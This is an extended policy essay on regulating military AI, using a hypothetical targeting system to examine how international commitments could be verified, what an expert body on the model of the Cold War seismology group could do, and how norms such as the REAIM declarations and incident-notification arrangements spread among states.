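Test records provide more information about the system itself. A good record lists the software version, the terrain and the errors, but it is evidence only about that version in those conditions. The developer or the military's own testing office usually holds these records. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a weapon whose developers trained it on many landscapes but validated it only in temperate Europe. It may do badly in the tropics, even though its training data covered them, because engineers repeatedly tuned it to the place where they tested it. Its performance may also drift after deployment.

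Releasing test records can also involve a sharp trade-off with security. A file revealing that Sextant confuses irrigation pipes on trailers with rocket launchers would reassure a neighbour that the army had looked for errors, but an enemy who read it could disguise its launchers as irrigation trailers. The army could release only the types of terrain and an overall error rate, but the neighbour would then have to trust whoever wrote the summary.

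### Hardware and software in the field

Satellites or inspectors can count armed drones. According to Altmann, a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would have been the easiest rule to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and mounting points. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. States could still exchange photographs and dimensions of each type, as European states have done for tanks. This would help them count drones, but would not show which ones can choose their own targets.

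Investigators can learn more by taking apart the drones they recover. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones because they lose so many. Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone could not attack autonomously, but finding one proves little, since it may only help a human operator to aim. A drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated on its own. Sophisticated military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, so this method works best on cheap ones. It can also leave a dispute unresolved. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. A senior Turkish official denied that anyone had used it that way but accepted that Turkish drones were capable of it.

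*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, proposes a "verification zone" inspection for software on a working system. Inspectors would examine only the parts that AI must not control, such as those that govern the use of force. The inspection could show that no AI program was able to fire the weapon on the day of the visit, without exposing how the weapon navigates or recognises objects. A later update could still give an AI program that ability. The method would also be little help with Sextant, where a human already makes the final decision.

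### Records of use

Under the most developed proposal for autonomous weapons, outsiders would check afterwards whether a human controlled each attack, instead of inspecting the weapons' software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) first set out the idea in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, and Altmann has since described it in detail.

The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the orders, and the names of the operator and commander. The weapon would separately record when it fired. The state would keep both records in secure "black boxes". Software would then compute a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record, but that cannot be used to reconstruct it. "Glass boxes" would store the hashes with the time. The station would also send its hash to the weapon immediately after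 the attack, to prove that the two had a working link. An international body would collect the hashes through inspections or a secure connection.

Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, the body would ask for the original records of some attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It would recompute the codes from these records and compare them with the ones it had collected. Any difference would show that someone had changed the record.

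This avoids much of the trade-off, because the codes are useless to an enemy and the state controls the records until they are out of date. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible next to that of the weapons. But matching codes show only that nobody changed a record after its creation, not that the army recorded every attack or that the operator thought carefully before pressing the button. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and that states may refuse to hand over the originals.

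### Monitoring large-scale computing

Most technical work on verifying AI agreements is about the computing power that companies and governments use to build the most advanced models, not about military systems. The reason, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is that software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, while hardware is easier to restrict. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods. States could use five of them, including satellite images and financial intelligence, without the other side's permission. Three others need access to data centres, chip factories or developers, and the last two need special features in the chips.

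*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is the most detailed plan. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and breaks verification into four questions. Did a declared computation happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did the declared data centres do anything else? Are there any undeclared data centres? Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest point, so a system of checks is about as reliable as its least reliable answer. The plan proposes six layers, each of which could eventually answer all four questions.

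| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | AI chips keep signed records of what they computed | Versions exist, but are probably not secure enough | A rival may distrust the manufacturer; states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides sample the data passing between chips | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Matching the data to a declared task is unsolved |
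| Analogue sensors | Meters track power use, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Needs research, new sensors and trusted computers | Small tasks can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Familiar from other agreements | Some people lie well |
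| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepts and cyber operations | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people are the most ready, and it helps that the largest projects involve many people. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, though automation may shrink those numbers. Governments could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. The plan also has to work even if a government and its chip suppliers cheat together.

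Work published in 2026 has filled in parts of this plan. The simplest hardware method checks where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers. A chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because signals cannot travel faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as non-invasive and suggests using export controls to try out tools for later agreements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a cryptographic method that fingerprints all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This method addresses two of the four questions, whether declared work is genuine and whether known data centres are doing anything else. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the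 tools treaties need most, such as meters built into chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development.

Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete system that states could quickly extend. Delay is risky, however. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in advanced AI and finds that states have less and less time to respond to secret violations as computing capacity grows.

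### Why data centre monitoring would miss Sextant

Baker's conclusion is about AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. Many military systems need far fewer, as a rough calculation shows.

Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the largest models of 2024 took about 10^25 operations (individual calculations). If an H100, a widely used AI chip, completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that training takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 29 days on 10,000 chips.

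Suppose Sextant's developers have 100,000 labelled pictures and show each one to their recognition model 100 times, for a total of 10 million viewings. If each viewing takes 3 × 10^11 operations, a reasonable figure for a fairly large image-recognition model, the total is 3 × 10^18 operations.

| | Frontier model | Sextant's recognition model |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 10^25 | 3 × 10^18 |
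| Chips and time | 10,000 chips for 29 days | One chip for about two hours |
| Power, including cooling | About 10 megawatts | About one kilowatt |

The frontier model needs about three million times as much computing. Even at a tenth of the efficiency, Sextant's developers could finish within a day on a machine that draws less power than many electric kettles.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a computing facility must be for outsiders to miss it. A facility with 10,000 H100 chips needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller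 facilities, but a state that actively hid a facility might conceal a considerably larger one. Sales information cannot fully make up for what satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the facilities for only 15% of the total.

Stricter rules would not close the gap. Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the lowest limits. It would monitor training runs of at least 10^22 operations and groups of chips equivalent to at least 16 H100s. Training Sextant's model would take only one chip and about 1/3,000 of the operations limit. Monitoring the data centres that states declare would not help much either. If sensors could account for 99% of the computation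 in the frontier example, the remaining 1% would be enough to train Sextant's model more than 30,000 times. Whistleblowers are also a weaker safeguard, because a handful of people could do the work.

Monitoring could matter more for command software built on frontier models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists limits on frontier models specialised for military purposes among the rules states might check, although it acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. Even when an army needs a large model, it may adapt one that a company trained openly for civilian customers, which takes relatively little computing. Inspectors could then confirm everything about the original training and still not know that the model was helping to select targets.

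### Three levels of verifiability

What outsiders can establish about a commitment depends on the kind of evidence available to them. Three levels cover the possibilities:

1. Declarations only. The state announces a policy, says that it reviews and tests its systems, or reports how many it has. Others can look for contradictions in public sources and their own intelligence, but have no agreed way to check.
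2. Documents and processes under agreed access. Outsiders read legal reviews, training materials, test files or records of attacks, and question the people responsible. They can find out whether a process exists and whether its records are consistent, but the state still produced those records.
3. Technical measurement. Outsiders measure something for themselves, such as the number of drones at a base, the power use of a data centre or the components of a recovered weapon.

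For military AI, the third level mostly covers equipment. An outsider could confirm that Sextant's army owns a certain number of drones, but most of what its neighbours would want to know about the program falls under the first or second level. Records with hash codes are at the upper end of the second level, because the state cannot rewrite them later without being detected.

The second level may also be more realistic politically. In a separate 2026 analysis of past treaties, the Alva Myrdal Centre concluded that AI rules based on a system's capabilities would be most feasible with less intense verification, which might mean more compliance mechanisms but less intrusive inspections. States can make the second level easier to reach by choosing commitments that leave evidence. For example, a promise that a human will approve every attack could reach it, because each attack would create a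 record. A promise never to develop software that can attack without approval would stay at the first level, since a few engineers could write such software on an ordinary computer.

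## Could a body build expertise that rival states would trust?

An international body could probably build expertise that rival states would trust if it kept to narrow technical questions, used evidence that no state needs to hide, and let rival governments send their own experts. The best precedent is a group of seismologists from both sides of the Cold War, who spent twenty years working out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The group designed the core of a monitoring network long before governments agreed to negotiate the ban.

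A similar body for military AI would be a standing group or centre that assesses evidence, answers governments' technical questions and trains officials, but has no power over anyone. A defence ministry considering buying the targeting program Sextant could ask which test results to demand from the contractor. The body would answer in general terms and publish the answer for every state, including the ministry's enemies.

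### What states say they lack

In 2025 the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain convened five regional consultations on military AI, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran the discussions. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that many participants said their countries were short of skilled people, money and digital infrastructure. They worried about depending on foreign systems not designed for local conditions, and about not knowing how to buy such systems responsibly.

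Latin American participants said that their region had no established expertise and no community connecting engineers, lawyers, companies and officials. In Africa, participants mentioned a shortage of local data and technical literacy. Institutions in the Asia-Pacific region had trouble finding funds, and the Pacific islands were often missing from the discussion. Some delegations wanted to share good practice on legal reviews of weapons. Participants wanted help, but they also asked what "capacity-building" involves and what should come first.

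These are the states' own accounts, and governments have an incentive to ask for help that others will pay for. But their concern about buying is well founded. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, warns that states may become dependent on the suppliers of the systems they buy. A buyer needs to know whether the supplier can change the system remotely, which country's laws the supplier must obey, and whether the contract allows audits. Sextant's contractor, for example, could replace the recognition model in an overnight update, and the army's test results would no longer apply. An expert body could supply template contract clauses and a checklist for buyers without learning any secrets.

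Argüello would train states' officials to evaluate and supervise military AI systems before helping those states obtain sensitive ones. This order makes the training less likely to speed up the spread of military AI.

Few governments would object to better procurement advice for small states, but producing a technical finding that the United States, Russia and China would all accept is much harder.

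### The seismologists who started before the negotiators

Underground nuclear explosions shake the ground much as earthquakes do, so a ban on them depended on whether distant instruments could tell the two apart. Governments' early statements on this were unreliable. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test in September 1957. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 kilometres away, which would have made a ban look almost impossible to monitor from abroad. After an outcry from scientists, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres. Even that figure was doubtful, because it relied on an Alaskan recording that contained many similar signals from the same day.

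Experts from East and West met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, describes the meeting as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The British proposed up to 170 monitoring posts, which were never built. The posts would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which the Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The lower estimate suited the Soviet government, which wanted few inspectors on its territory.

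More one-off meetings followed until 1973, when two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such meetings would never produce a result. Sweden proposed a permanent group to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and the Conference created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. The group was to specify a network of stations, a way to exchange their data, and centres to process it. The Soviet Union missed the first session but had joined by the fourth, a year later. India, Pakistan and both German states also took part in the early sessions, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

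In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, Dahlman (2013) explains that governments with no intention of banning tests could join the group because its work did not replace negotiations or commit anyone to start them. The work was also limited to seismology for political reasons. But it had official status, which Dahlman believes made states more willing to send experts and pay for stations. The group met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people in many countries built and tested equipment.

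By 1978 the group had settled on a design with more than 50 stations. Each station would routinely report a few basic measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only on request. The group then ran three global tests of the system.

| Test | Participants | What the group tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Summaries of signals, with data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
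| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Full recordings, direct computer links and a fourth centre in Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | A single prototype centre near Washington, which the treaty's organisation later replaced |

Most of the events in these tests were natural earthquakes, so Soviet and American scientists could practise together without revealing anything about their weapons. When negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they adopted the basic design from 1978. The software and many of the experts moved to the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

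### Earthquakes for software

Seismologists could detect nuclear tests from abroad because explosions send waves across borders, even when governments want to keep them secret. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, a Norwegian seismic station recorded every US and Soviet test in the official records that researchers checked after the Cold War. Software sends out no such signal, so a group of AI experts could not discover what armies were hiding.

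Such a body could still copy the method of practising on harmless data. Suppose laboratories in Beijing, Moscow and Washington each train a public image-recognition model on desert pictures and run it over farmland. Each takes 1,000 detections that the model scored at 90% and counts how many are correct. If all three find about 600 rather than 900, nobody has to trust a rival's laboratory to believe that the scores are misleading. Every defence ministry would learn something about programs like Sextant without any laboratory using a military system.

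States could also jointly test methods of proving that a human approved each attack. Altmann's secure records of attacks still need a systematic study of how an army could cheat. In a test using records from training flights, some teams could try to forge the records while others tried to detect the forgeries. The results would help governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons and those that only want better discipline in their own forces.

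### Who appoints the experts and who approves the text

In the seismology group, governments set the question and chose who would answer it, but scientists did the work and wrote the reports. A government is more likely to believe a finding when its own expert helped to reach it. But such experts may defend their government's position, as the two estimates in 1958 suggest. The best protection against this is to publish the data and methods so that other scientists can repeat the work. It was outside scientists who challenged the figure of 400 kilometres.

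Long service helped too. The group had only two chairmen in twenty years, and *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) notes that Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout. International bodies usually rotate their chairs, which is fairer to member states but makes a long technical project harder to run.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN agencies set up in 1988, gives governments much more control over the wording. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the governments selects the authors. The authors review published research and write long chapters. Government delegates must then agree by consensus on each line of a short summary. The authors attend to make sure the summary still agrees with the chapters.

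This procedure makes the summary hard for governments to disown, because their delegates have accepted every sentence. It also lets governments remove what embarrasses them. In 2014 they cut figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary on limiting climate change, but the figures stayed in the full report.

Line-by-line approval would probably work worse for military AI. Any major power could strike out a sentence that seemed to describe one of its weapons, and several have already voted against much milder texts. Line-by-line approval is also slow. The climate panel's last full cycle of reports took about eight years, and Sextant's contractor might replace its recognition model many times in that period. Governments could instead approve the questions in advance and let the experts publish the answers under their own names. Governments would then find it easier to reject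 an unwelcome answer, but it would still be published.

Experts sometimes influence governments without any official body. In a 2019 article on lessons from nuclear weapons, Maas argued that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The best-known example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American scientists and strategists had argued for years that missile defences would only push the other side to build more missiles. Some took this idea into government, and others discussed it with Soviet scientists at private meetings. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. It is hard to say how much these experts contributed, because Moscow also had military reasons to want limits on American defences.

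The nearest equivalent for military AI may be a private US-Chinese dialogue that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have organised since October 2019. Participants in UNIDIR's consultations named it among the efforts that build trust. People in private talks can explore ideas that officials cannot yet endorse, but the talks don't produce findings that other states can rely on.

### The bodies that exist now

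The UN's new scientific panel on AI cannot do this work because its mandate excludes military uses. The closest thing to a permanent expert body is UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which opened on 17 June 2026, the last day of the informal exchanges in Geneva. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) describes the Centre's work as research, dialogue and practical help. The Centre's early plans included a study of AI agents, a study of how military AI spreads, and a lexicon of AI security terms.

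The Centre is best equipped to train and advise officials. UNIDIR already ran a database of national AI policies and a yearly fellowship for women diplomats. UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), published in October, cover technical, legal and political questions. States asked for this sort of help in the consultations. The Centre is less like the seismology group, in which governments committed their own experts and equipment to joint tests.

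UNIDIR manages the Centre, with advice from a council and a consultative forum. The UN secretary-general appointed UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss. The institute is autonomous, and its authors take sole responsibility for their reports, so governments cannot edit the findings line by line. But it depends on their money. South Korea and Spain paid for the report on the consultations, and seven European governments and Microsoft support the program that produced it. A Russian or Chinese official could easily dismiss the program's supporters as Western.

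The Centre has a broader base of funders, which according to Geiss includes five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. That makes it harder for any of them to call the Centre a rival's project. But paying for a research centre commits a government to very little, and voluntary funders can stop paying if they dislike a report. The Centre would be safer if governments promised money for several years and each government's share were limited.

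ABC News reported that UNIDIR would launch the Centre's forum on 22 October to bring together people from "every relevant sector and all over the world". Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. An open forum can help a small state find an engineer or a lawyer, but it is too broad to settle a technical dispute. Geiss has publicly asked whether "we" are going to let machines target and kill humans. Many people share that concern, but states that oppose a ban may take his question as a sign that the Centre has chosen a side.

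It is too early to judge the Centre by its results. In November, UNIDIR (2026) announced an event to review its first six months.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has produced more detailed proposals, but it has a weaker claim to neutrality. The Dutch government launched it, and a former South Korean foreign minister, Yun Byung-se, chaired it. Its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, argues that armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start. The network of specialists it recommends would fill a gap. But Russia opposes the resolutions and summits on military AI that the Dutch and South Korean governments have led, so it would be more likely to accept such a network if another institution ran it.

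| | Seismology group | Climate panel | UNIDIR's Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Each government sends its own | An elected bureau chooses from nominees | UNIDIR |
| Who controls the text | The experts | Governments approve the summary line by line | UNIDIR and its authors |
| Who pays | States pay for their own experts and stations | Governments contribute voluntarily; authors work unpaid | Voluntary funders, including five nuclear powers |
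| Main evidence | Seismic data that states share | Published research | Research and consultations |

### Secret systems and private knowledge

One objection is that public experts would never see the systems that matter most. They could not say how often Sextant is right, because its army would keep the test results secret. If they were given security clearances, an American expert reading Russian files would look like a spy, and the group could not publish the evidence behind its conclusions. Each side would then have to take the other's word for what the files contained, which an expert body should make unnecessary.

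The group should therefore stay away from classified material, even though it will know less. It could still learn a lot, because armies often adapt commercial tools, and problems such as automation bias also occur in civilian work. States could also contribute accident reports with names, places and technical details removed. A ministry would learn what to ask about its own systems, but not whether a neighbour's program had passed its tests.

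Companies hold much of the best knowledge about military AI, which may be a harder problem than secrecy. Participants in the consultations said that developers largely determine how military AI behaves through their design choices, data, testing and maintenance. They added that large technology companies often discuss responsible use, while specialised defence firms may not. In September, SIPRI held a closed two-day dialogue between states and industry on lawful military AI (SIPRI 2026). Closed meetings may help companies speak frankly, but outsiders cannot check what they say.

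Companies also have an interest in an expert body's conclusions. An engineer who explains why one model fails may work for a firm that sells another. The body could take evidence from companies, publish their military contracts alongside it, and leave the conclusions to people with no financial stake in them. This would exclude some of the most knowledgeable engineers from writing the reports. Government testing laboratories could supply replacements, but probably only in the few countries that have strong ones. UNIDIR is drafting voluntary guidelines for industry, but better conduct by companies would not by itself give the experts access to what the companies know.

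### When study becomes a reason to wait

A government that wants no rules can always ask for more research, and the history of the test ban gives good reason to be suspicious of such requests. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963. The expert group had its basic design by 1978, but states took another 18 years to finish the treaty, which has still not entered into force. The nuclear powers went on testing for most of those 18 years.

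The scientists probably did not cause this delay. The superpowers kept testing because they wanted new warheads, and would have done so even without an expert group. When the politics changed after the Cold War, negotiators completed the treaty in under three years, with a tested monitoring system ready. Nobody can know how long they would have taken without that system.

Such a long wait would be worse for military AI, because the experts' findings would soon be out of date. Dahlman makes a similar point about seismology, where civilian networks improved so much that monitoring systems fixed by a treaty risk becoming obsolete. An expert group on military AI therefore needs deadlines and questions linked to decisions states are about to make.

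In the talks on autonomous weapons, the parties to the weapons convention have until 2028 to work out a possible accord. They could ask a technical group to test whether records can prove that a human approved an attack, and to report by the end of 2027. As with the seismologists, the mandate could state that taking part commits nobody to a treaty. Russia or any other party could still block the mandate. In that case, UNIDIR could host the same tests on a voluntary basis, but laboratories in rival states would need their governments' permission to join.

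## Could a body spread norms among states that accept no binding rules?

A body could probably persuade many armed forces to name contacts, publish their policies and report some accidents, because a state can do all this without giving up any weapon. Changing how they use AI in combat would be much harder. More than 50 states endorsed a set of voluntary principles on military AI in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed another in 2024. A third, more specific text had only 35 endorsements when it came out in February 2026.

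### How norms spread

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described the spread of norms as a life cycle with three stages. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) applies this model to military AI. In the first stage, emergence, a few governments or campaigners propose a norm and try to persuade others. If enough important states accept it, a cascade begins, in which more states join partly because others have. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm as a matter of course. The process can stall or reverse at any stage.

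Suppose a norm requires armies to test a targeting program in each new kind of terrain before relying on it there. The norm is emerging while a few diplomats argue for it at conferences. It cascades when governments that had no part in writing it adopt it for fear of looking careless. Armies have internalised it when an officer doesn't need to look up the policy before refusing to use Sextant over farmland where it hasn't been tested.

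| Stage | What a body could do | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Draft model policies; bring officers and engineers together to test the wording | Ministries copy the wording into their own policies |
| Cascade | Publish comparisons of national policies; organise peer reviews | States outside the original group adopt the norm, including its members' rivals |
| Internalisation | Train officers and lawyers; repeat the same reviews for years | Commanders follow the norm when it costs them something |

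In a peer review, officials from several other countries would read a state's policy, question the people who wrote it and publish suggestions. UN members already review one another's human rights records in this way, though friendly governments often criticize each other only mildly. UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence could provide the training. States can adopt confidence-building measures, such as warnings about accidents, at any stage.

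Sweijs and Romansky argue that a norm spreads more easily if it is adoptable, verifiable and enforceable. A body without powers can do little about enforcement, but it can do more about verification by favouring norms on conduct that other states can observe.

Model policies are already available. On 19 October 2026 UNIDIR published its final guidelines for national strategies on AI in security and defence. UNIDIR's *Draft guidelines for the development of a national strategy on AI* explained that they were needed because most national AI policies left out defence or barely touched on it. Only a handful of strategies had a section on the subject, although the UN secretary-general had urged states to "urgently develop national strategies". UNIDIR intended the guidelines to cover every stage of a strategy, from drafting and adoption to later review.

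The guidelines will probably matter most to governments that want a policy but don't have one. The United States and China already have their own. Downloads and launch events would be poor measures of success, because a ministry could copy the guidelines into a document and then ignore it. A better measure would be to count national strategies again in a few years and check whether the new ones name an office with the staff and authority to carry them out.

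### The three REAIM summits

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands started with South Korea. Officials, military officers, companies and researchers attend, and the hosts invite states to endorse a document that is not legally binding.

| Summit | Document | Attendance | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 100 countries, counting those represented only by companies or researchers | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
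| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 90 states | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 states | 35 at the close, 45 later | No | No |

The endorsement totals for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean research institute. The figure of 35 is the count on the last day in A Coruña, reported in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Other states signed afterwards, and a later list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. The later count is fairer to compare with the earlier totals, and it is still clearly lower.

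The 45 states make up less than a quarter of the UN's 193 members. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that cascades seldom start before about a third of states have adopted a norm, or about 65 today. One of their examples, the ban on anti-personnel mines, had the support of about 60 states in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The Seoul document on military AI also drew about 60 endorsements, but support then shrank. The comparison is loose because the mine campaign had a single, easily understood demand, while REAIM has a long list of principles that few voters have heard of. The threshold is also only a rule of thumb, but 60 endorsements clearly do not guarantee a cascade.

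The new list is also heavily European. Thirty-one of the 45 states are in Europe, counting Turkey, Armenia and Georgia, while four are in Africa and three in Latin America. A norm with so little support outside one region will be hard to spread to states that had no part in writing it.

### The rise and suspension of the Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI at the first REAIM summit, in February 2023. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Defense and Munitions. The declaration's ten measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training to reduce automation bias, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

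In March 2024 the endorsing states met near Washington and set up working groups to compare how they were carrying out the measures. The groups gave officials a reason to keep meeting, which a summit document alone does not. The United States suspended the initiative after the change of administration. Pearson writes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the Trump administration "torpedoed" its predecessor's efforts on military AI.

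The other states could have kept following the ten measures, since they did not need American permission to test their own software. But the meetings depended on American leadership. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that REAIM could take over some of the declaration's work on training and expertise. A single government would find it harder to shut down a small secretariat with several funders than a program in its own foreign ministry.

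### Why endorsements fell

Horowitz and Kahn mainly blame great-power politics. Governments unsure where they stand with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. The United States and China also sent much smaller delegations to A Coruña than to Seoul. Several people at the summit gave reporters a similar explanation, and RSIS mentions European fears that the United States might annex Greenland.

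The list of endorsers fits this explanation only in part. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are the only EU members that did not endorse the text. The first four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, so they had good reason not to annoy the United States. They may equally have wanted to avoid limits on weapons they might need against Russia. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine endorsed the text, and they border Russia too.

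American opposition cannot be the whole explanation. Two months earlier, 167 states had backed the General Assembly's resolution on military AI even though the United States opposed it, but that resolution committed them to little more than talks. The REAIM (2026) text was more specific, recommending audit trails, incident reporting, a national official responsible for military AI, and a link between each system and the uses for which the army has tested it. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told reporters that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies.

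The A Coruña text was not very demanding. States need to share information only "where consistent with national security", and they need only consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The Political Declaration had already covered legal reviews, testing and training. The Seoul document was stronger in one respect, because it supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the A Coruña text does not mention.

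A third possibility is that states moved their attention to the UN. RSIS rejects this explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea led REAIM and also sponsored the UN resolutions. But a foreign ministry with few staff may still prefer the forum where every state has a vote.

Endorsements most likely fell because politics made signing harder just as a more specific text gave governments more to object to. Endorsements are a poor measure of support for limits on military AI, although RSIS treats them as one. A government may refuse to sign for diplomatic reasons and still test its systems properly, or sign and change nothing. The fall in endorsements would be stronger evidence that the norms were failing if the states that did not sign had also relaxed their own rules on testing or legal review.

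### A directory of contacts

Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to carry on without waiting for the United States and China. A body set up by the middle powers could start with a list of people to call.

The UN already has such a list for cyber incidents. In 2023 a working group open to all member states agreed by consensus to create it, and the list opened in May 2024. Each state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. The UN's disarmament office keeps the list up to date and regularly sends test messages to see who replies. More than 100 states have joined.

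The directory came late. UN experts had already agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace in 2015, and all member states later reaffirmed them, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*. Neither the norms nor the directory has stopped governments from breaking into one another's networks. But the directory has the more modest purpose of letting a government ask quickly whether an attack came from where it seemed to.

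Military AI could have a directory sooner because states can copy this one. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) examines cyber diplomacy for lessons of this kind, and the A Coruña text recommends national focal points and directories. For military AI, each state would need a policy official and a duty officer who could find out at any hour whether anyone had ordered a particular drone flight. The body would test the listed phone numbers twice a year and tell members which ones nobody answered.

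### Reports on national policy

The body could next ask each state to complete the same short questionnaire every two years. It would publish the answers side by side and leave blanks for states that did not reply.

The questions would need answers that someone could check. They could ask which office can stop a deployment, whether lawyers review decision-support systems as well as weapons, and whether engineers repeat the tests after a software update. An army could answer all three about Sextant without revealing how well the program recognises rocket launchers. "Do you use AI responsibly?" would be a less useful question because everyone would answer yes.

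Candid states would probably attract the most criticism in the first round, because they would have disclosed more for critics to examine. The body should therefore publish only which states answered each question at first, and compare the quality of the answers in a later round of peer reviews.

### Warnings about incidents

The best precedent for incident notification is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and some had collided. Under the agreement, their captains were to avoid simulating attacks on the other side's ships, use agreed signals, and warn of exercises that could endanger shipping. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés. Their officers also met every year to go over complaints, and continued to meet through some of the worst years of the late Cold War.

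Unlike REAIM's principles, the agreement was binding. But it had no inspectors and didn't limit the number of ships, so neither navy had to reveal secrets or give up any strength. Dangerous encounters became less common, although in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

The agreement worked largely because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. Rivals could adopt similar rules for the visible behaviour of drones, such as how closely they approach a ship or whether they fly towards it as if to attack. They could not do the same for a commander who approves Sextant's recommendations too quickly, because the other side would not see it happen.

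Suppose that an army's drone flies across a border because of a software fault and crashes near a radar station. A notification system could work as follows:

1. The army's duty officer sends the neighbour's contact a standard form giving the time, the place, the type of aircraft and whether anyone ordered the flight.
2. The neighbour's officer confirms receipt and asks whether other aircraft are on the way.
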